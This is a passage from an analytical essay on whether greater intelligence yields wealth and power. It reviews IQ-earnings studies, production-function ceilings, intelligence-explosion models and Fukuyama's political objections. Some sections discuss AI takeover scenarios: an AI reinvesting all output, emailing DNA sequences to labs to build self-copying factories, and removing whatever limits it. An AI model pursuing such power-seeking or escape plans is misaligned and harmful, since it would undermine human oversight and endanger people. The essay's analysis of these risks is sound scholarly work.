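Cortés and Moctezuma never took intelligence tests, so researchers cannot separate the role of ability in the conquests from that of experience or luck. In the late twentieth century, the armed forces of Sweden, Finland and Norway tested the intelligence of most young men in those countries, and researchers have since matched the scores to later earnings. An American survey allows the same comparison on a smaller scale. The tests were taken years before the careers, which a fair test of the argument requires, but they measure intelligence only in the narrow, IQ-type sense.

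### Income and wealth

Zagorsky (2007), in *Do you have to be smart to be rich?*, used a survey that has followed a large group of Americans born between 1957 and 1964. Holding various other factors constant, he found that each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year. He found no statistically distinguishable link between IQ and net worth (what people own minus what they owe). According to Scientific American, people with an IQ of 105 had a higher average net worth than people with an IQ of 110.

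Grace argues that someone with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, can expect a better salary but not a fortune. Grace cites a range of roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year in extra earnings. Scientific American printed the same range in its article on Zagorsky, multiplying 30 IQ points by $202 and by $616. Zagorsky's published abstract gives $234 instead of $202, which would raise the lower end to about $7,000 but wouldn't change Grace's point.

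The result on wealth is less secure. Zagorsky's analysis controlled for schooling, and The Wilson Quarterly (2008) reports that each additional year of schooling, beyond a certain point, was associated with more than $2,200 in additional net worth. If more intelligent people stay in school longer, comparing people with equal schooling hides part of the effect of intelligence on wealth. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* (Gladstone and Barrett, 2023) adds that a study which looks only for a straight-line relationship can miss a curved one. Its sample was 5,858 British people born in a single week of 1970 who took ability tests at age 10. At 46, those with higher scores tended to have more savings, though the correlation was only 0.13.

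Swedish tax records support the advocates' case more strongly for wealth than for income from work. In *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023) matched the enlistment scores of men born between 1951 and 1975 with their incomes in 2005–2007. One step up a standardised ability scale was associated with about 22% more income from work, but about 80% more income from capital, such as interest, dividends and profits from selling shares or houses. The gap narrowed but remained large when they compared brothers. It also remained after they allowed for education, occupation, earlier savings and inheritance. Abler men also earned higher returns on what they owned.

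This is the best evidence in these studies that intelligence helps people turn money into more money. But an 80% gain adds little if a man has almost nothing invested.

### What a correlation of 0.3 means

A correlation measures how closely two things rise together, from 0 for no straight-line relationship to 1 for a perfect one. IQ and income had a correlation of 0.30 in Zagorsky's data on 7,403 people, according to *Smart and rich?*, a figure in a Macmillan psychology textbook.

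Suppose the average income is $50,000, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is $40,000, and the correlation between IQ and income is 0.3. For someone with an IQ of 130, which is two standard deviations above average, the best guess is an income 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above average. That is $24,000 more than average, or $74,000. The guess will often be badly wrong, because the incomes of people with the same IQ still have a standard deviation of about $38,200, only slightly less than the $40,000 for the whole population.

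Statisticians square the correlation (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09) and say that IQ "explains" 9% of the variance in income, where variance is the square of the standard deviation. This is not a negligible effect. If incomes followed a bell curve, a person with an IQ of 130 would earn more than a randomly chosen person with an IQ of 100 about two times in three. Real incomes have a longer tail of very rich people, so these figures are only a guide.

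Cognitive ability predicts schooling much better than it predicts pay. *Has Cognitive Ability Become More Important for Education and the Labor Market?* reviews older studies that typically find a correlation of around 0.6 between ability and educational attainment, which means ability accounts for about 36% of the variance in attainment. A good part of the advantage in schooling therefore does not carry over to pay, much as value would be lost at each step in Bostrom's chains of conversion.

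### The highest earners

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) studied 59,000 Swedish men and found that average cognitive ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, roughly an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them in wages, whereas they should have scored highest if intelligence were the main route to riches.

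Keuschnigg and colleagues attribute the plateau to family advantages and luck. A model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, described in Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, illustrates how luck could produce it. In the model, many people try repeatedly to succeed, and each early success makes the next more likely. Extremely skilled people succeed nearly every time, so a lucky start adds little to their record. Moderately skilled people can do just as well if they get a lucky start, and they are so much more common that the lucky few among them fill most of the places at the top.

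The level of the plateau is less surprising than it looks. Even without a plateau, a correlation of 0.3 would mean that the top 1% of earners had an average IQ of only about 112, because people of ordinary intelligence far outnumber exceptional ones. The flattening itself would count against the advocates, but it doesn't appear in other countries.

*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), a preliminary note, repeated the analysis for Finland, with 336,000 men in its most restrictive sample. On average, men in the top 1% of earners scored at about the 80th percentile of the army's test. Men ten percentiles lower in earnings scored at about the 68th, and men twenty percentiles lower at about the 60th, so scores rose faster with earnings towards the top. A later paper by Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found the same pattern in Finland and Norway, with more than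 350,000 men in each country, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024).

Terviö called the difference from Sweden a mystery. He suggested that the countries might separate wages from business profits differently, or that some future high earners in Sweden hadn't tried hard on the test. The top 1% of the Swedish sample also contains only about 600 men, against more than 3,000 in Finland. The Finnish and Norwegian results deserve more weight because they are based on many more men and agree with each other, and the Swedish result alone can't show that higher intelligence stops raising income.

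In Finland and Norway, men with very low intelligence scores were almost absent among the top earners, but some men with high scores earned very little. Ability therefore looks more like a requirement for high earnings than a guarantee of them. The Finnish army also gave a personality test covering traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation, and scores on it were related to earnings in nearly the same way. According to *Evolving Returns to Personality* (Izadi and Tuhkuri, 2024), a study of half a million Finnish men, the market value of cognitive skill fell between 2001 and 2015 while that of other traits rose.

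Pay can also rise for reasons unrelated to ability. Böhm and Metzger (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, found that wages in Swedish finance rose sharply over several decades, but the talent of the people working there did not improve, either on average or at the top.

### Chief executives and politicians

Wages are an imperfect measure of power, so it also helps to look at people who run companies. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018), by Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer, used the enlistment scores of more than a million Swedish men. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability and the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height. These scores are well above average but far from unique, since for every chief executive of a large company, more than a hundred managers had a better combination than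 the median chief executive and did not run a large company.

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) found that Sweden's municipal politicians and national legislators scored higher on cognitive tests than the population they represented. They also scored higher than their own brothers, so family background can't explain the whole difference. The result partly reflects whom the parties promote, because Swedes vote mainly for party lists. Grace accepts that elected representatives are cleverer on average, but describes the difference as a slight shift in the distribution. Within the elite, differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament are unrelated to cognitive ability, according to Linköping University's 2023 summary of work by Keuschnigg and colleagues.

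Intelligent people are therefore more likely to hold power, but not because power goes to the most intelligent. Grace also observes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world.

### Differences within the top 1%

Most studies put everyone with a very high score in one group, which could hide the effect of differences among them, the effect that advocates care about most. The top 1% begins at an IQ of about 137, and Wai (2014) notes that a third of the range of ability lies above that score.

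The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971 and David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow later directed, followed very able people for decades. Its researchers gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a college entrance exam hard enough to separate the very able from the exceptional at that age. Within the top 1% of ability, the top quarter had roughly three times the bottom quarter's odds of later holding a patent and roughly twice its odds of being among the highest-paid 5%. These results are strong evidence against some researchers' claim that extra ability stops mattering above an IQ of about 120.

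In 2014 Lubinski, Benbow and Harrison Kell reported on 1,650 participants from the top 1% of ability, at about age 50. Together they held 681 patents and had published more than 7,500 scholarly articles. About 4% had tenure at a major research university, and 2.3% were senior executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies. That share of executives is many times higher than in the general population, but almost 98% of the participants did not reach that level. The study also can't completely isolate the effect of ability, because a child who learns at 13 that she is exceptional may get more encouragement and better teaching.

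### Are human differences too small?

Defenders of the argument can reply that people are all nearly equal in intelligence. Yudkowsky has argued that the distance between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny on a scale that also includes mice, so a machine far more intelligent than Einstein could gain far more wealth and power than the differences between people would suggest.

Grace responds with evidence from chess. Players have Elo ratings, and a 400-point lead means scoring about ten times as many points as the opponent. She puts the gap between the best and worst players at about 2,000 points, and the gap between amateur play and random moves at 400 to 2,800, based on guesses from a question-and-answer website. On these figures, the human range is wide compared with the gap below it. Computers also took about four decades to get from amateur play in the 1950s to beating the world champion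 in 1997.

Chess shows that small differences in brains can produce large differences in performance. But much of the range in performance comes from practice, and Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about intelligence above the human level (see the section on when more intelligence stops yielding more). Chess is also awkward evidence for either side, because a player with a lead of 2,000 rating points wins almost every game but rarely gains much money or influence from it.

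Defenders of this reply face a problem. If a difference as slight as the one Bostrom sees between humans and other animals can decide which species controls the planet, differences in intelligence between people should matter enormously too, but they matter only moderately. Defenders can answer that our ancestors crossed a threshold, but data on people can't show whether there is another one above us.

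### People who want something else

A second reply is that clever people often don't seek power. A mathematician who would rather prove theorems than run a bank has a high score and a modest salary, which weakens the measured link between intelligence and income, even though she might have been a good banker. Many participants in the study of precocious youth became professors.

Different tastes must explain some of the weak link between intelligence and power, but probably not all of it. The Swedish managers had already chosen careers in business, where promotion brings money and authority, yet many who were better qualified on paper than the typical chief executive did not get the top job. Tastes can also explain only part of the weak link with wealth, since most people would accept more of it. Grace notes that many of those who become rich through mental ability do so by displaying it,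 as novelists, comedians and songwriters do. Engineers and scientists, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, less often become extremely rich. She suggests that this may only reflect which fields give most of the rewards to a few winners.

An AI with an ambitious goal would not ignore banking out of lack of interest, as a mathematician might. The human average is therefore a poor guide to what the AI would attempt, but the managers' experience is still relevant to how often attempts succeed.

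### What one person can take

Individuals also face limits on what they can gain. A person has one body and 24 hours a day, can hold only a few jobs, and pays tax on the income. Someone who thinks twice as well cannot do a thousand people's work. A program can run in many copies at once, so this limit applies much less to machines, which is probably the best reason to expect their returns to intelligence to differ from ours.

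Other limits would restrict machines more than people, since people, unlike machines, can own companies. The effect of taxes is also uncertain. Bastani and colleagues found that the Swedish tax system widened the gap between the rewards to ability in work and in investment.

The gains from people's thinking may also go mostly to others. Terviö cites Finnish research in which about 7% of men with the highest score on one part of the army's test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. But the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations in the second half of the twentieth century, and most of the rest went to consumers.

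If that is right, ability should matter more for countries than for individuals. Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann tested this in *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?* (2012), which compared pupils' scores on international maths and science tests with economic growth in 50 countries from 1960 to 2000. A country whose average score was one standard deviation higher grew about two percentage points a year faster. After 40 years, that would make it more than twice as rich as a country that started out equally rich. A standard deviation is a large difference, though smaller than the gap between Japan and Mexico on recent tests. Schooling and starting income alone explained about a quarter of the differences in growth, and adding test scores raised this to about three quarters.

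Growth may instead have raised the scores, since richer countries can pay for better schools and many of the tests took place late in the period. In 2017, Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye compared scores with growth in the years that followed and found a much weaker relationship. Hanushek and Woessmann had defended their claim with evidence from immigrants to the United States. Immigrants who had gone to school in high-scoring countries earned more, while those from the same countries who had gone to American schools did not. This is good evidence that skills learned at school raise wages, but it doesn't show how much they raise a country's growth. It also concerns what schools teach rather than native ability.

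Even if the spillovers are as large as Hanushek and Woessmann think, they support Origin more than Conversion, because they would show that thinking makes societies rich. An inventor who keeps 2% of the value of an invention has used intelligence to create wealth mostly for other people. To become rich this way, a machine would need some way to keep a much larger share.

### Beyond the human range

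Human data become sparse at levels of intelligence well below those that advocates describe. The following table uses three invented formulas for average income. Each gives $50,000 at an IQ of 100 and about $65,000 at 130, which is within Zagorsky's range. The last column extends the formulas to a hypothetical IQ of 1,000, which no test could measure.

| Formula | IQ 115 | IQ 130 | IQ 145 | IQ 1,000 |
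|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each point adds $500 | $57,500 | $65,000 | $72,500 | $500,000 |
| Each point adds 0.9% | $57,200 | $65,400 | $74,800 | $159 million |
| Gains shrink towards a limit | $59,100 | $64,900 | $68,600 | $75,000 |

At an IQ of 145, the highest and lowest incomes the formulas predict differ by about $6,000, which is small compared with how much incomes vary among people with the same score. About one person in 740 scores that high, so Zagorsky's sample should contain about ten of them. At an IQ of 1,000, the highest predicted income is more than 2,000 times the lowest.

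The much larger Finnish and Norwegian samples favour a curve that steepens at the top, which gives the advocates some support. But these samples also include no one more than a few standard deviations above the average, and only evidence from non-human minds could show which formula holds beyond that range.

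## When more intelligence stops yielding more

One of the three invented formulas levels off at $75,000 however high the IQ goes. Economists have a standard explanation for why real returns to intelligence might also level off. Thinking has complements, meaning other inputs that make it more productive, and once those run short, more thinking adds little. A better recipe, for example, gets more good bread out of a bag of flour, but it can't get a hundred loaves.

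### Ten times the thinking, the same pair of hands

Economists put numbers on this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. With two equally important inputs it looks like this:

$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}I^{\rho}+\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=1-\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

- $Y$ is output.
- $I$ is the amount of intelligence at work.
- $K$ is the amount of physical input, such as machines, materials and hands.
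- $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical inputs, producers raise their ratio of thinking to physical inputs by $\sigma$%.
- $\rho$ is $\sigma$ rewritten in the form the formula needs.

The inputs are complements when $\sigma$ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. If $K$ stays at 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, $\rho$ is −1 and the formula becomes 2 ÷ (1/I + 1/K). Raising intelligence from 1 to 10 then gives 2 ÷ 1.1, or 1.82, and raising it to 1,000 gives 2.00. If $\sigma$ is 2 instead, the same increases give 4.33 and 266.

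| Elasticity | I = 1 | I = 10 | I = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2.11 | 2.79 | 2.83 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.94 | 16.6 | 512 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.33 | 266 | None |

Every elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling, but the ceiling's height depends heavily on the exact value. Raising the elasticity from 0.6 to 0.9 lifts the ceiling from less than 3 to 512.

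In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) build a larger version of this model to explain why AI experts and economists like themselves disagree so much about AI. They borrow the word *effector* from robotics for anything that acts physically on the world, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. Intelligence makes effectors less wasteful, and when no waste is left, more intelligence adds nothing. They call this *intelligence saturation*. For example, better teaching materials help a class, but somebody still has to run the classroom.

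Kording and Marinescu's ceiling depends on holding the productivity of the physical side fixed in all their simulations, an assumption that advocates should question. The general form of their model lets this productivity vary, and ideas such as Hall's aluminium process and the post-war centrifuge raised it. So the simulations show what more thinking can do with a given set of tools, but leave out the better tools it could invent.

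### Where the elasticity comes from

Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of 0.6 and acknowledge that nobody has measured it directly. They took the figure from studies of how easily American manufacturers replace workers with machines, reasoning that machines are more like the physical input and workers more like the intelligent one.

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between the many tasks that make up an economy. They also rely on earlier work on machines and workers, including a review of many studies that arrived at 0.3 and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They point out that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If computers could easily replace everything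 else, firms would have bought so much computing power that this share would have risen.

Neither kind of evidence isolates intelligence. A factory worker contributes manual labor as well as intelligence, and the computers of 2000 could do calculations but couldn't judge which ones were worth doing.

AI research is a more direct case, because its main inputs are researchers' thinking and computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily one input can replace the other, known as the elasticity of substitution. In its baseline model, the two are strong substitutes. In an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity is close to zero. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments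 can replace large ones.

Papers from 2026 mostly work out what would follow from each possibility. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity between 0 and 1, but lets the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrink as AI improves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, training and running the models as inputs that might run short.

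*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a more hopeful assumption. About 70% of US research and development spending goes on labour, so the paper supposes that 10% more thinking yields about 7% more research effort, however much thinking there already is. A thousand times the thinking, with the same laboratories, would then yield about 126 times the effort. But we can learn very little from today's spending share about the effect of such a large increase, as opposed to a small one. A 70% share is equally compatible with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between thinking and laboratories, in which case a thousand times the thinking would yield only 3.3 times the effort.

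### When the factories can grow too

People use part of what they produce to build more physical inputs, so these inputs don't stay fixed. The growth rate of capital is the saving rate times output per unit of capital, minus the rate at which capital wears out.

Suppose a country saves 25% of its output, 5% of its capital wears out each year, and each dollar of capital produces a third of a dollar of output a year. Capital then grows by 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 3.3% a year. If unlimited intelligence, at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, doubles what the same capital produces, each dollar of capital yields two thirds of a dollar and capital grows by 11.7% a year. It doubles about every six years instead of every 21, and after fifty years it has grown roughly 250-fold instead of fivefold.

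In this version, output has no final ceiling as long as intelligence stays abundant. But existing capital limits what can be produced at any moment, and more intelligence can't push growth above 11.7% a year. That is a little faster than China grew during its boom decades, and it would transform the world within a lifetime, but not within a month.

A machine might beat this limit by saving more. People consume part of what they produce, while a machine with a distant goal could reinvest everything, which would raise growth to about 62% a year and double capital in under a year and a half. The other way is to find capital that reproduces faster. In one scenario in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. If such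 factories could make their own weight in new factories every day, output per unit of capital would be about 365 a year instead of a third.

Yudkowsky and the economists disagree most on this point. Bacteria can double in twenty minutes with enough food, so fast copying is physically possible. But bacteria mainly make more bacteria, and nobody has built a general-purpose factory that copies itself anywhere near that fast.

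### Weak links

The equal-weights ceiling is a special case of a formula in Jones and Tonetti's paper. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share $s$ of the economy, while everything else stays the same. Output then multiplies by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so at an elasticity of 0.5 infinitely good software would add about 2%. Jones and Tonetti use half of all labour income, which is a third of GDP, as a rough stand-in for every task a person could do at a computer. At their elasticity of 0.3, infinite productivity in those tasks would raise output by about 19% (they round it to 18%). At 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 output more than triples.

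More intelligence stops raising output when the remaining tasks are weak links, the tasks that limit what the whole process can produce. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

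Even infinite automation of 95% of the economy would multiply output by only about 3.6 at an elasticity of 0.3. If machines then took over the last 5%, the limit would vanish and growth in the model would explode, so most of the gain comes at the very end. A superintelligence that outdid people in nearly every domain would be close to that point if it also had robots, but the remaining domains could still limit output.

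There is some historical evidence that growth comes from machines taking over new tasks, not from their getting better at the ones they already do. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had been confined since 1950 to the tasks they did then, American business would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth. They estimated which tasks machines took over, and when, by asking ChatGPT, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". One of their main findings is that machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but that figure would shrink to 0.1 if the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT reported.

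Their forecasts vary greatly with how fast machines improve. If AI continues the historical pattern, average income in 2060 is only 13% above its existing trend. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because he expects automation sooner than Jones does. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints.

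Jones also argues that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they slow its benefits, because when every link is essential, breaking one can stop the whole chain. An AI that is superb only at software would add little to the economy, yet somebody could use it to attack the financial system. The ceiling on production does much less to limit the damage a clever attacker can cause.

### Finding a way round the limit

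In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei suggests that people should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", much as an air force asks whether it is short of pilots or planes. He runs the AI company Anthropic and expects AI to bring enormous benefits, but he writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He lists five things that could hold back even millions of copies of a machine smarter than a Nobel Prize winner.

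| Limit | His example | What thinking might do about it later |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a fixed time | Learn from test tubes what used to require animals |
| Need for data | Physicists have many theories and too few results to choose between them | Help build a bigger particle accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | The motion of three bodies under gravity | Very little, in the general case |
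| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials; people's habits | Improve the trial system, or make trials less necessary |
| Physical laws | The speed of light; the energy needed to erase a bit | Nothing |

Amodei differs from Kording and Marinescu in the last column. He thinks other inputs will severely limit what intelligence can do at first, but that it will increasingly overcome those limits. In biology, he expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. This is about a tenfold acceleration, much less than the number of AI copies and their speed alone would suggest.

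He expects a gain as large as tenfold because he thinks a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive most of the progress in biology. He believes that ability limits these discoveries, because the same few people often make several, many could have come years earlier, and the projects were often small and poorly funded. His main example of delay is the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which he says grew out of a bacterial immune system known since the 1980s but not put to use for another 25 years.

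The CRISPR example is weaker than it sounds. Researchers noticed the repeated stretches of DNA in 1987 but didn't demonstrate that they were part of an immune system until 2007, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012. A cleverer biologist might have closed the final five-year gap, but closing the earlier twenty-year gap would also have required the genomes of bacteria and viruses that other people spent those years sequencing. Successful researchers also find it easier to get funding and good students, which helps them succeed again.

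A reader in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei: Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident there is no way to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. This is a fair point, since few people in 1885 would have predicted how Hall would get around the need for sodium. But ignorance about ways around a limit is not evidence that one exists, let alone that it would be quick.

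### Ideas that get harder to find

Returns to thinking can also shrink because people make the easy discoveries first. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth of American research with its results. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by then as in the early 1970s. Kording and Marinescu, citing this work, say that research productivity falls by 8 to 10% a year across fields. The paper's best-known figure, for the American economy as a whole, is a slower decline, with productivity halving about every 13 years. Even at that rate, a country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

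This is good evidence about adding more researchers of roughly the same ability, which was Julian Simon's hope. It is weaker evidence about Continuation, because extra researchers can't replace an abler one on problems like Grace's level-ten theorem. Kording and Marinescu reply that medical research became less productive even though researchers have also had vastly more computing power since the 1990s. But those computers processed data for people who still chose the hypotheses, so we can learn little from them about a machine that could choose better ones.

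Yudkowsky is more interested in what happens when the researchers work on their own intelligence. He compares this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each atom that split caused an average of $k$ more to split. A reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor ran at 1.0006, and its activity doubled every two minutes until he shut it down.

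Suppose an AI makes an improvement of size 1 to itself, which lets it make another of size $k$, then one of size $k^2$, and so on. If $k$ is 0.5, all the improvements ever made add up to 2. If it is 0.9, they add up to 10. At 1 or above, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky sketches three outcomes:

- *Fizzle*, with $k$ below 1. Each gain in performance takes exponentially more computing, so the machine's first improvement is nearly its last. Even millions of copies of John von Neumann would accomplish little more than one.
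- *Combustion*, with $k$ just above 1. This is how the world economy already grows, and machines gradually make it grow faster, with no single AI standing out.
- *Explosion*, with $k$ well above 1. One machine rewrites its own software or acquires more hardware and pulls far ahead of everybody else.

He favours the last, partly on the evidence of human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not become exponentially harder to produce. He admits that this is heavily simplified. Selection pressures were also changing, since culture was making larger brains more useful, and how hard improvements were for evolution may not show how hard they are for engineers.

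The reactor comparison leaves out the complements, which can change $k$ along the way. An AI that has found all the improvements it can test on its existing chips has to wait for more chips. If experiments and thinking are as complementary as the pessimistic estimate from the four AI firms suggests, $k$ falls below 1 until the chips arrive. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but by less than many people imagine, because of limits like these. Yudkowsky answers that uranium bricks don't push the control rods back out, whereas an intelligent agent looks for ways to remove whatever is slowing it down.

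### Headroom

Some tasks can't be done much better even when every input is plentiful. *Headroom* is the distance between the best human performance and the best performance possible, and Grace gives examples of tasks with almost none. Nobody can beat a careful human at tic-tac-toe, because perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. She also guesses that forks are already 95% as good as they can be, so even the best possible designer could improve them by only about 5%.

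Other tasks seem to leave a lot of room to improve on human performance. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so it was predictable that machines would be much faster at arithmetic. Grace suspects that people also do other kinds of thinking with mental abilities meant for something else. For example, she seems to use her intuitions about water to think about macroeconomics. Contests also leave room for improvement, in the sense that a player can always gain by being better than the opponent. But if prosecutors and defence lawyers both get brilliant AI assistants, verdicts may stay much the same.

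Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, though she doesn't think it is obvious. One reason to agree is that the limit depends on how a task is defined, and a broader definition can leave more room for improvement. She lists getting energy out of fuel among the tasks where people are near the limit, and the best gas boilers do turn more than 90% of a fuel's energy into heat. A heat pump gets around this limit by moving heat indoors from the air outside. If a power station burns the same gas at 60% efficiency and the electricity runs a heat pump that delivers three units of heat for each unit it uses, the house gets nearly twice as much heat as from the boiler, which no improvement to the boiler could achieve.

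### What nobody can predict

Prediction is half of the working definition of intelligence. In *chaotic* systems, small errors grow exponentially, and prediction gets harder so quickly that more ability hardly helps.

Suppose a weather forecast starts with an error of a hundredth of a degree, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once it is ten degrees out. The error has to grow a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings, or 20 days. A superintelligence with instruments a thousand times more precise could forecast 40 days ahead. The real atmosphere is harder to predict, because errors in its smallest swirls grow faster, and many meteorologists put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. Amodei makes the general point that an enormous increase in computing power extends predictions only slightly.

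Chaos limits control less than prediction. A sailor who can adjust her sails every hour doesn't need a forecast for the whole crossing, and physicists have stabilised chaotic lasers with tiny, well-timed nudges. But an agent with no physical means of making such adjustments has to choose a plan in advance and hope it works. Chaos therefore does the most harm to the kind of agent that advocates of the argument want to show can win.

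Plans that depend on people are uncertain for other reasons too. Grace thinks schemes might get only slightly more complicated than ours before uncertainty overwhelms them. If a plan has 20 steps that each work 90% of the time, the whole plan works about 12% of the time. If each step works 99% of the time, the plan works about 82% of the time. How much of that gain better judgement could achieve depends on how many failures come from poor judgement and how many from events that nobody could have foreseen.

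### Why cities lack clean water

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama denies that a shortage of intelligence is what holds back economic growth today. Part of his argument is that if China, America and Europe grew 10% a year, they would soon run out of land, water, energy and almost everything else. The worked example above has the same problem, because building 250 times as much capital requires materials. Simon would answer that people find substitutes through ingenuity. They often have, but never at that speed for that long.

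Fukuyama also argues that designers have to build things, watch them fail and try again, and that no superintelligence could simulate real materials well enough to avoid this. That claim is too strong, since car makers already replace many crash tests with simulations, and AlphaFold replaced a great deal of laboratory work. More plausibly, better simulation reduces the number of failed prototypes, but never to zero.

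His best example is about politics. An engineer at a leading AI firm predicted that advanced AI would soon be able to bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good municipal water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay more for water, and unionised workers fear losing their jobs to automation. Business owners don't want anyone digging up the street, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many places, armed water mafias buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. A superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles, but Fukuyama says "it will have no way of overcoming them".

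Advocates can reply that overcoming opposition also takes intelligence. Somebody has to work out which streets to dig up first, what to offer the workers, and how to show the minister that the system will pay for itself. If a machine can out-argue champion debaters, it may be better at this than any mayor.

Phnom Penh, Cambodia's capital, is evidence that such skill matters. In 1993 its water authority lost about 72% of its water to leaks and theft. Under a new director, Ek Sonn Chan, the loss fell to about 6% by the end of the 2000s, and nearly the whole city had water around the clock. He installed meters, punished corrupt staff and rewarded good ones. These changes required no new invention, and Cambodia was poorer and less stable than many countries whose cities still lack clean water. So Fukuyama is wrong if he means that ability never overcomes political obstacles.

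But Ek Sonn Chan also had things that intelligence could not replace. Foreign donors paid for the pipes, and the prime minister backed him when he raised prices. He has said that an army general once held a gun to his head in a dispute over a water meter, and that he came back with armed police and cut off the general's supply. A machine could have drafted his plan, and might have improved it, but it could not have brought the police unless someone with authority over them had agreed.

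Persuasion stops working when the other side would lose from the change. Suppose a new water system is worth $50 million a year to a city's residents but would cost the water sellers $10 million a year in profits. If the residents paid the sellers $20 million a year to accept the system, both would be better off. But the sellers have to believe that the payments will continue after the pipes are laid, and the residents have to believe that the sellers won't take the money and break the pipes anyway. Paying off one gang may also attract another. A brilliant negotiator can find this deal and explain it to everyone, but it holds only if a court, a police force or a long record of kept promises backs it.

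## Whether a lead in intelligence beats larger holdings of everything else

Ek Sonn Chan could call on foreign donors, a prime minister and armed police. According to the Priority premise, which ranks intelligence above every other resource, a clever enough agent could start with none of these and still overtake people who have them all.

### Head starts

Under Priority, a clever newcomer has the advantage over a rich rival. Grace distinguishes Priority from the head-start claim that whoever has more control now will gain more later, which would give the rival the advantage.

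Early leads have sometimes grown. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) says that most economies grew at similarly slow rates until the Industrial Revolution, when the industrialising countries pulled away, and it compares AI to that revolution. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, an article from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, reports that income per head in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Britain would have needed to grow only about 0.7 percentage points a year faster over those 225 years to widen the gap this much.

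Head starts have also shrunk, as when Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States by adopting existing technology. None of these changes happened because one population suddenly became cleverer than another, so they are evidence about head starts but not about Priority.

### A catch-up model

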